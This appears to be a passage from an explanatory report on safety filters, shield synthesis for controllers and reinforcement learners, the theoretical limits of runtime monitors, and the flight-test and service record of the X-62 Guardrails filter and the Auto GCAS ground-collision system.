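4. It takes h to be the smallest margin found in the whole simulation, including the margin at the end.

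The states where h is not negative make up the implicit safe set. For a geofence, a virtual wall around the permitted airspace, Guardrails converts the distance to it into a time to collision, because 1 kilometre leaves much less time at high speed than at low speed.

For the g-limit, Guardrails clamps the command without any blending, because the load factor follows the commanded value closely. If the pilot asks for 7 g and the limit is 4 g, the aircraft receives a command for 4 g.

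### Five flights and fourteen test points

The tests took place with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base from 9 to 20 September 2024. Singletary and his colleagues published the results in March 2026. The pilot completed 14 test points (planned manoeuvres with a set purpose) over five flights. The instructions included trying directly to exceed the limits.

The g-limit allowed load factors from 0.2 to 4 g, and the pilot pulled hard on the stick to demand far more. The commanded load factor stayed within that range, but the measured load factor went outside it by fractions of a g.

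For altitude, the team set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot started just under 21,000 feet, tried to climb through the ceiling, and then tried to dive through the floor. The aircraft stayed within both limits. The weight λ remained below 1 throughout, so the pilot always had some influence. λ fell quickly when the pilot turned away from a limit.

The pilot flew straight at the geofence, and Guardrails banked the aircraft until it was flying parallel to the fence. The pilot then commanded aggressive rolls towards the forbidden side for about 25 seconds, but the aircraft hardly responded. λ was close to 1 during this time, so the pilot had almost no control over the roll or the load factor.

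Later tests combined the limits. In one, the aircraft reached the altitude floor while turning away from the geofence, and the pilot pulled up hard. Guardrails let the aircraft climb but limited the command to 4 g. In another, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits for ten minutes. The aircraft did not cross an altitude limit or geofence in any of the reported tests.

The team counts all 14 test points as successes, but it also describes several blemishes:

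- The measured load factor went slightly beyond its limits.
- When the pilot kept pushing against the altitude floor, the aircraft bounced gently up and down.
- Guardrails began to intervene relatively far above the floor, where the pilot could still have flown freely.
- In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. The team suggests that future versions could limit the pitch angle and the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

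The loss of speed reflects a gap in the specification. Guardrails did not control or limit airspeed, so the aircraft could slow down sharply without breaking any rule the filter enforced.

### What the theorem proves and what the flights show

The theorem applies to a simplified aircraft with eight state variables. The aircraft is a point mass in still air, its nose always points along its path, and its roll rate and load factor follow their commands with a simple lag. The theorem proves that no pilot command can take this aircraft out of the safe set if it starts inside and the backup turn works as described.

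In the model, the load factor approaches the commanded value without ever passing it, so clamping the command guarantees that the load factor stays within the g-limit. The VISTA's real control surfaces and actuators have more complicated dynamics, and its load factor overshot the limit by a fraction of a g. The team could have prevented this with a lower clamp or a better actuator model, but accepted it because the simpler design was good enough for the test. The overshoot did no harm at 4 g, though the same error would matter more if the limit were close to the load that would break the wing.

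The team defends simple models by noting that they have worked for drones, four-legged robots and hopping robots, and by citing theory that may extend a guarantee from a simple model to the full aircraft. This gives some reason for confidence, but it is weaker than a proof about the VISTA.

Sensor errors are another difficulty, because an error in the estimate of the present state also makes the simulated backup path wrong. In *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026) surround the estimated path with an envelope that is certain to contain the true one, and require the whole envelope to be safe. They prove that a safe command then always exists, even when the commands are limited. The proof requires a known bound on the sensor error, and they have tested the method only in simulation.

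The flights show, as no theorem can, that the filter ran on a real jet with real sensors and delays. They also show that the altitude and geofence limits held against a pilot who was trying to break them, which is a harder test than ordinary flying. But there were only 14 test points. If they were independent random trials, 14 successes would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 19 per cent. The altitude floor was also far above the ground, so the tests could not include the consequences of a miss. The developers reported their own results, and Singletary is chief executive of 3Laws, a company that sells this kind of safety technology.

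In one combined test, the pilot ended the run by taking over from Guardrails. That is sensible in an experiment, but the theorem applies only while the filter is connected.

### Pilot authority and smoothness

The bouncing at the altitude floor came from how the blend shares control. When the pilot pushes the nose down, the aircraft approaches the floor, λ rises, and the backup pushes the nose up. This restores some margin, so λ falls and the pilot's command again outweighs the backup's. The cycle repeats as long as the pilot keeps pushing.

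The team could have reduced the bouncing by giving the backup a larger share near the floor, so that it flew the aircraft almost alone. Lowering β in the formula has this effect. For a car with 10 metres to spare, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 per metre raises λ from 0.37 to 0.61, and a full-throttle command then produces braking of 3.7 m/s² instead of 1.0. But a smaller β also makes the filter act further from the limit, and Guardrails already intervened early. The team could also have used a more forceful backup manoeuvre. It made neither change, because it prioritised leaving the pilot adequate control near the limits.

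To ease this tradeoff, Van Wijk and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed formula for λ with a calculation of the smallest λ that satisfies the CBF inequality along the simulated backup path. In their simulation of an aircraft at a geofence, the ordinary blend swung between almost full pilot control and almost full backup control, and the aircraft rocked from side to side. With the new filter, the rocking disappeared. The filter needs 24 differential equations for the eight-variable aircraft instead of 72, and a short formula gives λ without a numerical optimiser. It still mixes all commands in the same proportion, so it cannot correct the roll without also changing the pilot's pull on the stick.

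Blending can be smoother than optimisation. In Singletary and colleagues' pendulum simulation, the optimising filter oscillated near the edge at aggressive settings, while the blended one did not. They attributed the oscillation to numerical instability in the optimisation. Smoothness therefore depends on the tuning and the numerical method as well as the type of filter. The version that van Wijk and colleagues propose has not yet been tested with a pilot who resists its corrections.

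## How is a shield built from logical rules, and what can no monitor enforce?

The filters on the racing drone and the X-62 kept continuous quantities, such as height and load factor, within limits. Many safety rules instead concern the order and timing of events. For example, a valve that has just opened may have to stay open for a few seconds. A shield is a monitor that an algorithm generates from such rules. Engineers write the rules, and the algorithm works out which commands the shield must correct and what to replace them with. *Shield synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017) sets out the method for controllers that are too complex to verify, and extends it to human operators, who see a list of the commands that are safe at each moment.

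### Writing the rules as an automaton

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, 1 to 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

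These rules translate into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", so XX means "two steps from now". With one step per second, the rules are:

- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)
- G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

Under the third rule, if the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it must stay closed for the two steps after that.

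An algorithm turns the formulas into an automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows. Each arrow is labeled with the event that triggers that move. The states record only as much of the past as the rules require, such as how long the valve still has to stay open. An event that breaks a rule leads to an error state, so the tank stays within the rules as long as the automaton stays out of that state.

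### A game against every possible input

A second automaton describes how the water level can change. Combining it with the rules gives a diagram of 602 states, which the algorithm treats as a two-player game. One player, the environment, chooses how much water flows in and out, within the limits set by the second automaton. The other player chooses the valve setting and loses if the game ever reaches an error state. The winning region is the set of states from which this player can avoid errors forever, whatever the environment does. It corresponds to the safe set in the earlier examples.

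Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to find the winning region by working backwards:

1. Mark every error state as dangerous.
2. Look for states from which the environment can force a move to a dangerous state, whichever command the machine carries out. Mark these as dangerous too.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new. The unmarked states are the winning region.

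For the tank, the resulting shield blocks commands to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at the highest rate with no outflow would bring the level to 100. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could drain 3 litres. The shield has to allow for the worst case, even though someone may well turn on a tap.

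The heavy computation is done before the tank starts running. The shield then only looks up whether a command could lead out of the winning region. If it couldn't, the command passes unchanged.

### Two ways to correct the same mistake

The winning region determines when a shield must intervene, but often leaves several safe corrections to choose from. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the choice with traffic lights at the crossing of two roads. The controller may respond to sensors, pedestrian buttons, the time of day and the weather, so nobody can verify all of it. The shield has only two rules to enforce:

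- The two roads must never have green at the same time.
- Green must not pass from one road to the other without a step in which both roads have red.

Here r means red and g means green, and the first road's light comes first, so gr means green for the first road and red for the second. The automaton needs three states besides the error state: first road green, second road green, and both red. In the following run, the controller makes one mistake, at step 2, and two different shields correct it.

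| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | rr | **gg** | gr | gr | rr |
| Shield A | rr | rg | rr | gr | rr |
| Shield B | rr | rr | gr | gr | rr |

At step 2, Shield A gives green to the second road. This is legal, but at step 3 the controller commands green for the first road, and the lights cannot switch directly. Shield A therefore has to override a good command and show red on both roads. It returns control at step 4. Shield B responds to the mistake at step 2 by showing red on both roads. Any legal output can follow that, so Shield B can pass the controller's command at step 3.

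Both shields obey the rules, and neither intervenes before the mistake. Shield B is better because it overrules the controller for one step instead of two. To find such a shield without knowing what the controller will do next, the algorithm takes five steps:

1. It builds an automaton that detects wrong outputs, which are those that leave the winning region. After a wrong output, this automaton keeps track of every state that the controller could have intended. If the first road has green and the controller sends gg, it may have meant gr or rr, so the automaton follows both.
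2. It builds a small automaton that records whether the shield's output differs from the controller's.
3. It combines these with the rules into a new safety game. To win, the shield must obey the rules and may differ from the controller only during a recovery period after a wrong output.
4. It adds the requirement that recovery periods must always come to an end.
5. It solves the game and uses the winning strategy as the shield.

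The time it takes to build a shield can grow exponentially with the number of states in the rules, but does not depend on the complexity of the controller. Könighofer and colleagues built shields from rules for a bus arbiter, the circuit that decides which part of a chip may use a shared connection. This took a tenth of a second for rules with 3 states and 13 minutes for the largest set, which had 23 states.

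### How long the shield stays in charge

A shield is k-stabilising if, after each wrong output from the controller, the shield's output differs from the controller's for at most k steps in a row. Shield B achieves k = 1. The five steps above find the smallest possible k, if there is one.

For some rules, there is no limit on how long a shield may have to keep overriding commands after a single violation. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) describes a surveillance drone that flies between numbered waypoints, which planning software chooses from a human operator's high-level instructions. One rule requires the drone to leave a restricted zone within two steps. The operator tells the drone to wait at waypoint 12, inside the zone, and the shield sends it on to 15. The planner still issues commands as if the drone were at 12. When the operator asks for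 13, the drone cannot fly there directly from 15, so the shield sends it to 14. If the operator then wants to go back to 12, the shield has to deviate again, and the drone can stay away from its planned position indefinitely.

An admissible shield covers such cases. If some bound k exists, the shield achieves the smallest one. If none exists, it chooses a correction that ends the deviation as soon as possible for at least some future behaviour of the operator. For example, if the drone is at 14 but the planner registers it at 13, an instruction to wait at 13 gives the drone time to catch up.

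Both types of shield enforce the safety rules whatever the operator or controller does, but they return control only under certain conditions. A k-stabilising shield returns control within k steps of a mistake, whichever correct outputs follow, but the count restarts with each new mistake, so a controller that errs at every step might never regain control. Some versions also assume that no second mistake occurs during recovery. If one does, they still enforce the rules but make no further attempt to return control. With an admissible shield, recovery may depend on the operator's cooperation even if the operator makes no further mistakes. Humphrey and colleagues consider this reasonable because operators and planners are not trying to defeat the shield.

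### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a system

So far the rules have all been safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), proved that this is no accident for a large class of monitors. He considered monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break a rule. His argument has three parts:

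1. The monitor sees a single run of the program. It can therefore enforce only rules that each run obeys or breaks on its own.
2. The monitor does not know what the program will do next, and the program might stop at any time. It therefore cannot tolerate a forbidden beginning in the hope that later steps will put things right.
3. The monitor can reject a run only after a finite number of steps, so every violation must show at some definite moment.

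Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties. Schneider gives the example of a shop that takes a customer's money. A monitor can ensure that, after payment, the shop does nothing except serve the customer, but it cannot ensure that the shop serves the customer, because the shop could stop.

There are even some safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce. Suppose nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a resource. A violation occurs at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot prevent it by halting the program, because time keeps passing. Halting would work if the limit were ten program steps. Any machine that cannot stop instantly has the same problem, which is why the monitors in the earlier examples needed a backup manoeuvre.

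If several monitors each halt a program to enforce a different safety property, together they enforce all of them, because stopping a run early never breaks a safety property. The same is not true of monitors that command manoeuvres, as in the earlier case of the aircraft close to both terrain and forbidden airspace.

### Holding commands back

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker confirmed that a monitor that can only accept actions or halt the program enforces only safety properties. To study what a monitor gains if it can do more, they defined an edit automaton, which can also suppress a program's actions and insert others.

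Its extra power comes mainly from delaying actions. The monitor lets the program continue as if its actions had been carried out, but holds them back until the sequence as a whole is acceptable, then releases them all. Databases handle transactions similarly, so that a transfer between two accounts takes effect completely or not at all.

Edit automata can enforce any rule that an endless run obeys exactly when the run so far is acceptable at infinitely many points. The monitor must also be able to check finite runs, and the rule must permit doing nothing. One such rule is that a program that does anything must eventually record an audit. This is a liveness property, meaning that something good must eventually happen and that no finite run can show a violation. The monitor enforces the rule by holding back every action until the program performs the audit. It does not force the program to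 perform the audit, but if the program never does, no actions reach the outside world, which the rule permits.

Monitors still cannot enforce some liveness properties. Ligatti and colleagues consider the rule that a program must eventually release every resource it takes. With two resources, a program can always take one again before it releases the other. Each resource becomes free infinitely often, but the two are never free at the same time, so the monitor can never safely let through the actions it has held back.

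The method also assumes that the monitor can simulate an action before deciding whether to allow it. This fails if the decision depends on the reply to an email, because the reply comes only after the email is sent. Actions whose effect depends on their timing are also a problem, since a braking command is of little use if the monitor releases it ten seconds late. The method therefore loses most of its advantage for a vehicle, whose shield has to pass or correct each command at once.

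### Why a shield can preserve progress but not force it

If the traffic-light controller gets stuck and sends gg forever, Shield B keeps the lights red on both roads. This never breaks either safety rule, but no car crosses the junction.

A designer might add the rule that each road must eventually get a green light. However long a road has waited, its green light could still come at the next step, so the shield never has to act. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield that intervenes only when necessary would therefore never enforce the rule. They aim instead to preserve liveness, meaning that if the controller's own outputs satisfy the rule, the corrected outputs should too.

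A shield can break liveness rules that the original system satisfied. In another example, an arbiter shares two resources among clients. Whenever a request arrives, it grants both resources at once, although a safety rule allows only one. A simple shield corrects this by granting the second resource every time. The arbiter was granting each resource infinitely often, but after the correction no client ever receives the first. To prevent this, the designers add a condition to the game that the shield's outputs must satisfy all the liveness rules if the original outputs do.

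Another option is to replace "eventually" with a deadline, which turns a liveness property into a safety property. For example, Humphrey and colleagues' drone must reach its landing site within ten steps of a low-battery signal. The automaton must then count the steps, which can make the shield much larger. For one common rule pattern, a deadline of 12 steps led to a circuit of 49,840 logic gates.

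Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the STARs*, enforce liveness without a fixed deadline by no longer waiting until the last moment to intervene. Their shield works on a learned controller that assigns a probability to each action. The shield counts how often the controller passes up a chance to make progress, and each time raises the probability of the actions that would help. An adjustable parameter sets how fast these probabilities rise. They prove that the controller then achieves its goal if the shield starts in the winning region and has a correct map of which states each action can lead to. For a simulated kitchen with 2.2 million states, the calculation took about an hour.

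They also tried the shield on a simulated lunar lander, but they had no such map for it and used a crude grid instead, so the proof does not apply. The lander reached its pad in 87 per cent of 200 runs, compared with 31 per cent with a shield that enforced only safety and 10.5 per cent with no shield.

### Rules that compare several runs

Monitors also cannot enforce secrecy, for a different reason. Suppose a program reads a secret number and then prints "7". Whether it has leaked anything depends on what it would have printed if the secret had been different. A program that always prints "7" reveals nothing, but one whose output varies with the secret does leak information. Both programs can produce identical runs, so a monitor that sees only one run cannot tell them apart.

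A monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead. In Schneider's example, a program may not send any message after it has read a file. This prevents the file's contents from leaking through messages, but also blocks harmless ones. The rule works only if the designers have identified every way the program can send a message, and Schneider warns that some may be buried deep in the system.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that limits on probability raise the same difficulty. Suppose a machine's probability of failure must not exceed 50 per cent, and a coin toss sends it to one of two rooms. Each room has a safe button and one that causes certain failure. An operator who would press the bad button in only one of the rooms meets the limit, whichever room it is. A shield that never interferes with such operators must therefore allow the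 bad button in both rooms. But it then also allows an operator to press it in both, and that operator always fails. The shield observes only the room the machine has entered, so it cannot take into account what the operator would have done in the other.

Heck and colleagues conclude that no shield can guarantee such a limit for every operator without interfering with some safe operators. Ordinary shields avoid this conflict because they forbid failure altogether.

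### Shields for machines that learn

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A learner must try actions before it knows their consequences, so it may do harm long before it becomes competent. Their shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe action after the learner chooses it.

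When the shield replaces an unsafe action, the designers can either punish the rejected action or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. If they credit it, the learner has no reason to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always turns them into safe ones. Punishment discourages unsafe actions but does not guarantee that they disappear, so the shield has to stay in place after training in either case.

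The proof holds for any learner, but only in environments that match the model. Alshiekh and colleagues construct the game so that any behaviour the model excludes counts as a win for the shield. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply if water enters the real tank at 3 litres a second, a rate the model excludes.

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues report that by 2025 the best methods could handle models with billions of states, although real applications may need far more. Absolute guarantees are also unrealistic in many settings. For example, a delivery drone cannot rule out every collision if other aircraft behave erratically. Many newer shields therefore allow a small risk.

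Shields that limit the probability of failure usually check the risk of each action separately, which lets small risks add up. In an example from Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, one action carries a 10 per cent risk of failure, and the total risk over four steps must not exceed 10 per cent. If a shield allows the action whenever the remaining steps could be safe, an agent can take it four times and fail with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. Heck and colleagues write that common shields of this type guarantee no level of safety. Their own shields guarantee one by taking earlier choices into account. These shields become less restrictive as they process more records of past behaviour, but they may need a great many records.

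Other recent work tries to relax the requirements on the model. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) builds shields for robots, whose positions and movements vary continuously, and verifies in advance that the shield will always have a safe action available. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guarantees safety throughout training, but requires a finite model whose safety-relevant behaviour is already known. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead updates the shield with data collected while the agent learns. To improve the model, the agent sometimes has to explore beyond what the current shield allows, which reduces safety somewhat.

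## What has automatic ground collision avoidance shown in service?

Most of the monitors described so far have run only in simulators, on small robots or on a few test flights, but the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has flown on ordinary US Air Force F-16s since autumn 2014. It is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. *F-16 collision avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) reports that such crashes accounted for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 deaths.

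### The rescue of May 2016

Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident on 5 May 2016, when a student pilot from an allied country was training over Arizona with an Air National Guard squadron. He lost consciousness while turning at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots, because forces of that size drain blood from the brain. The turn became a dive, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude, altitude" and later "pull up". His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "two recover" three times. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

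The student, call sign Ocho, told Thuloweit in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that he had none of the tunnel vision that usually warned him of a blackout. He woke to the word "recover", was confused for a second, then saw the ground coming and pulled on the stick. Auto GCAS had already started its manoeuvre, and his pull tightened it.

Ocho could not have been relied on to respond to a warning in time. The aircraft lost more than half its altitude in ten seconds, and The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) gives the average blackout of this kind as 12 seconds, followed by another 15 seconds of recovery.

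*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2011) traces the history of Auto GCAS back to 1984, when a first version used a radar altimeter to judge the distance to the ground. The project had little money or priority until 2003, when the US Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to halve their accidents. A study in 2005 and 2006 then found that the rate of crashes into terrain had not fallen despite the Air Force's years of using numerous warning systems, and that fighters could meet that goal only with an automatic avoidance system.

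### From terrain map to pull-up

Auto GCAS repeats the following steps throughout a flight:

1. It uses the navigation system to place the aircraft on a digital terrain map.
2. It predicts the path that the aircraft would follow if the recovery manoeuvre began now.
3. It extracts a profile of the terrain ahead from the map.
4. It compares the path with the profile, with a buffer for errors in the recovery model, the map and the sensors.
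5. If the two touch, it flies the manoeuvre, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

Auto GCAS avoids the ground by rolling abruptly to wings level and pulling 5 g. In the terms used earlier, it is a latched Simplex monitor with an implicit safe set.

### Why preventing a collision comes third

The designers' first requirement was to do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, the second was not to impede the mission, and the third was to avoid the ground. Ranking ground avoidance last makes sense because pilots had switched off earlier warning systems that interrupted them for no good reason, and a system can't prevent a crash while it is off.

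To quantify the second requirement, a team that included Sweden ran test flights in 1997 to find out how early a recovery could begin before pilots considered it a nuisance. Pilots flew toward terrain in various conditions and pulled up by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated how anxious they had been when they pulled up, which showed whether they had done so earlier or later than they intended.

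Niedober and colleagues conclude from these flights that a recovery has to be timely and aggressive, using much of the aircraft's remaining manoeuvring ability. For timing, they found that a good approximation for all aircraft was to begin the recovery no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still miss the ground.

Earlier attempts had measured nuisance by height, and a rough calculation shows why time works better. If the speed V stays constant and the wings are already level, a pull of n times gravity out of a dive at angle γ costs a height of

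(V²/G) · ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))

where G is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 5 g pull at 600 miles per hour over flat ground, this gives:

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull | Height lost in the 1.5 seconds before it | Earliest acceptable start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 90 ft | 230 ft | 320 ft |
| 30° | 790 ft | 660 ft | 1,450 ft |
| 45° | 1,700 ft | 930 ft | 2,630 ft |

A fixed floor of 2,630 feet would make low flying impossible, but one of 320 feet would not leave enough height to pull out of a steep dive. An upside-down aircraft also loses height as it rolls upright.

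The combined allowance for all errors in the system must also fit within the 1.5 seconds. If the map might be wrong by some height or the aircraft might respond late, the recovery has to begin earlier. The designers therefore could not make Auto GCAS safer just by adding margin, and needed better maps and a better model of the aircraft.

### What the pilot can still do

Auto GCAS has an override, according to the manufacturer's description, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) notes that pilots can also turn the whole system off in flight. Auto GCAS is therefore a soft protection, meaning that the pilot can overrule it. An unconscious pilot will not do so, but a disoriented pilot might if the correct manoeuvre feels wrong.

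The pilot can also see an intervention coming. Two arrowheads on the head-up display move towards each other as the aircraft approaches the point of recovery, and meet when the recovery is about to begin.

Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* explains that the F-22's version does not follow the terrain. Instead, the pilot chooses a minimum altitude, which the software treats as an artificial floor. If the pilot sets it too low, that would weaken the protection even if the software worked perfectly.

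### The count of rescued aircraft

A "save" is a case in which investigators conclude that the aircraft would have crashed without the system. By August 2016 the count was four pilots, and Mönch, a defence publisher, reported eight in 2019. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, later reported 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the most recent save in July 2020. Its web page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The extra aircraft may be an F-22, since Lockheed Martin once credited the system with saving 11 pilots in F-16s and one in an F-22.

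The latest Air Force count that The Aviationist cites, from 2022, is 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved. In NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), an article of 2 December on Israel's decision to fit the system to its F-16s, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gives the manufacturer's latest total, which is also 12 F-16s, along with at least 13 pilots. Either Auto GCAS has not saved an F-16 since 2022 or the public count is out of date.

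The F-22 figure is open to dispute. The Air Force Safety Center counts three saves, but Lockheed Martin accepts only the second:

| Date and place | What happened | Who recovered the aircraft | Lowest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016, Gulf of Mexico | The pilot did not notice a descent of 9,400 feet per minute | The pilot, after an audible alert | 1,430 ft above sea level |
| June 2020, Alaska | The pilot, disoriented in cloud, rolled past the vertical and dived at about 600 mph | The software | About 2,600 ft above the ground |
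| March 2021, Pacific | The pilot lost sight of an opponent in a mock dogfight and dived at about 800 mph | The software | 1,730 ft above the sea |

The pilot flew the recovery in the 2016 case, so it wasn't a veto. The Safety Center counts it because the pilot was disoriented and, without the alert, would probably have gone through the 1,000-foot floor or hit the water. Lockheed Martin bases its lower number on a separate Pentagon review and says the F-22 recorded too little data for its usual analysis. The fixed floor makes such judgements harder because an aircraft that reaches it may still have room to recover above the real surface.

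The F-35 received Auto GCAS in July 2019, seven years earlier than planned, according to Lockheed Martin's *Life Saving Anti-Collision Software Integrated into First F-35s* (2019). The Safety Center told Popular Science that all active F-22s, almost all Air Force F-35As and about two-thirds of F-16s had it. The office that runs the F-35 programme expects the system to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of the fleet, but none of the counts of prevented collisions above includes an F-35.

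### What the 98 per cent figure measures

The Air Force Research Laboratory writes that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 crashes into terrain. Lyons and colleagues word this more carefully, saying that the designers intended the system to prevent up to 98 per cent of historical incidents. The figure therefore refers to the share of past accidents the system should have been able to stop, not its success rate in service. Doby forecast 90 per cent when the Air Force was about to field the system.

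Calculating a success rate from service would require both the number of aircraft the system saved and the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway. The published counts include only the saves. Twelve saves with no failures would be strong evidence, but with three failures the success rate would be 80 per cent.

Comparing the saves with earlier accidents gives a rough check on how well the system works. Between 1992 and 2004 the Air Force had 34 F-16 crashes into terrain, about 2.6 a year, with 24 deaths (Fabara 2012, *Keeping the warfighter safe*). The 12 F-16 saves up to 2022 come to about 1.5 a year, in a fleet that was only partly equipped. These numbers are compatible with a system that prevents most such crashes, but they are far too small to distinguish a 98 per cent success rate from 90 per cent, and the size and use of the fleet have changed since 2004.

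The historical method also assumes that pilots fly as they did before Auto GCAS. If they come to rely on it and dive lower or later, they will get into situations that the old accidents did not include.

### Crashes it did not prevent

Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot at the Air Force Research Laboratory, believes Auto GCAS has "essentially solved" ground collisions for the F-16 versions that first received it. Some of the deaths its supporters cite occurred in aircraft without it. In 2001, test pilot Major Aaron George and photographer Judson Brohmer died when their jet hit the ground. The commander of the Edwards test squadron told Thuloweit that an automatic recovery could have saved them.

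The US Navy was slower to adopt the technology. On 15 October 2024, an EA-18G Growler hit terrain near Mount Rainier in Washington state, killing both crew members. Its warning system could alert the crew but not take control. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) quotes the Navy's acknowledgement in budget documents that Auto GCAS "could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 mishaps" over two decades. The Navy had not released its investigation of the Mount Rainier crash when the article appeared, so it was unclear whether Auto GCAS would have prevented that one. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that installation on Growlers and the related Super Hornets was about to begin.

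Part of the delay was cultural. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, reports the view that crashes into terrain eliminate weak pilots, so good pilots don't need such help. Combat systems also tend to get funded before safety systems, so advocates of Auto GCAS presented it as both.

Auto GCAS is not designed to prevent mid-air collisions, which account for about 24 per cent of F-16 losses. Its map contains only terrain, so it cannot respond to other aircraft. The laboratory and Lockheed Martin have developed a successor, the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS), which also tracks other aircraft and takes the ground into account when avoiding them. It intervenes only at the last possible instant so that pilots can still practise dogfights at close range.

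Auto ICAS passed its flight tests in 2017, but the laboratory said several years later that it still could not field the system. The system can locate terrain from a map, but to avoid another fighter it needs that aircraft to transmit its position, speed and altitude continuously over a fast, encrypted data link. The link used in the tests was unsuitable for operational aircraft. The Pentagon projected that Auto ICAS would save 18 aircraft and eight pilots by 2040 on the F-16 and F-35 alone.

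### Do pilots trust it?

Koltai and colleagues studied 15 experimental test pilots who had all flown with Auto GCAS and had worked with it for a median of two and a half years. The researchers gave the pilots a questionnaire, interviewed them, watched test missions, and joined them at conferences and meals. Lyons and colleagues, who analysed the same part of the project, attribute the pilots' trust mainly to the absence of false alarms. The pilots reported that Auto GCAS did not act sooner than they would have. They also valued its reliability in tests, the arrowheads on the display, and a recovery manoeuvre that matched their own training.

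Niedober and colleagues put similar questions to 15 engineers. On a ten-point scale of automation, 80 per cent of the engineers chose level 7 as the highest they were comfortable with, as did 65 per cent of the test pilots. At that level, the computer does the whole job without asking first and then has to tell the human what it did.

Test pilots are an unusual sample because they helped to refine the system and knew and respected its engineers. Several of the researchers also worked for the organisations that developed it. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues then interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a longer study. These pilots generally trusted the system and tended to blame its faults on hardware. They saw no damage to the system's reputation when it activated, which the researchers had not anticipated.

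Ho and colleagues think the arrowheads could change how pilots fly on operations, a concern Lyons and colleagues had already raised. By showing exactly how much room is left, the arrowheads could help a pilot fly closer to the ground than before, and a pilot who overtrusts the system might even use it as a combat tool. This evidence comes from interviews, which can identify the risk but can't measure how often pilots take it.

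### What the assurance rests on

The largest body of published test evidence for the F-16 comes from a campaign at Edwards Air Force Base. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it totalled 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries, including some over the canyons of the Sierra Nevada. If all 1,600 succeeded and were independent random trials, they would rule out a failure rate above about one in 530 with 95 per cent confidence. But they were not random, because test pilots chose the dives, and the pilots were awake and ready to take over.

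The Marine Corps tested a similar system for its older F/A-18 Hornets between 2023 and 2025. It warns the pilot first and takes over only if the pilot does not respond. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) describes 64 flights with 177 test points. Sixteen of the flights went over desert and mountains only to check for unnecessary warnings or takeovers. The crews saw minor anomalies, none of which required a design change. Captain David Kindley, who managed the Navy's Super Hornet programme, explained to Defense Daily why such systems are hard to test: "how do you test that you didn't fly into the ground". Engineers can simulate many more dives than anyone can fly, but the simulations count as evidence only if the simulator is right. In the Marine Corps tests, the crews found that the aircraft behaved as the simulator had predicted.

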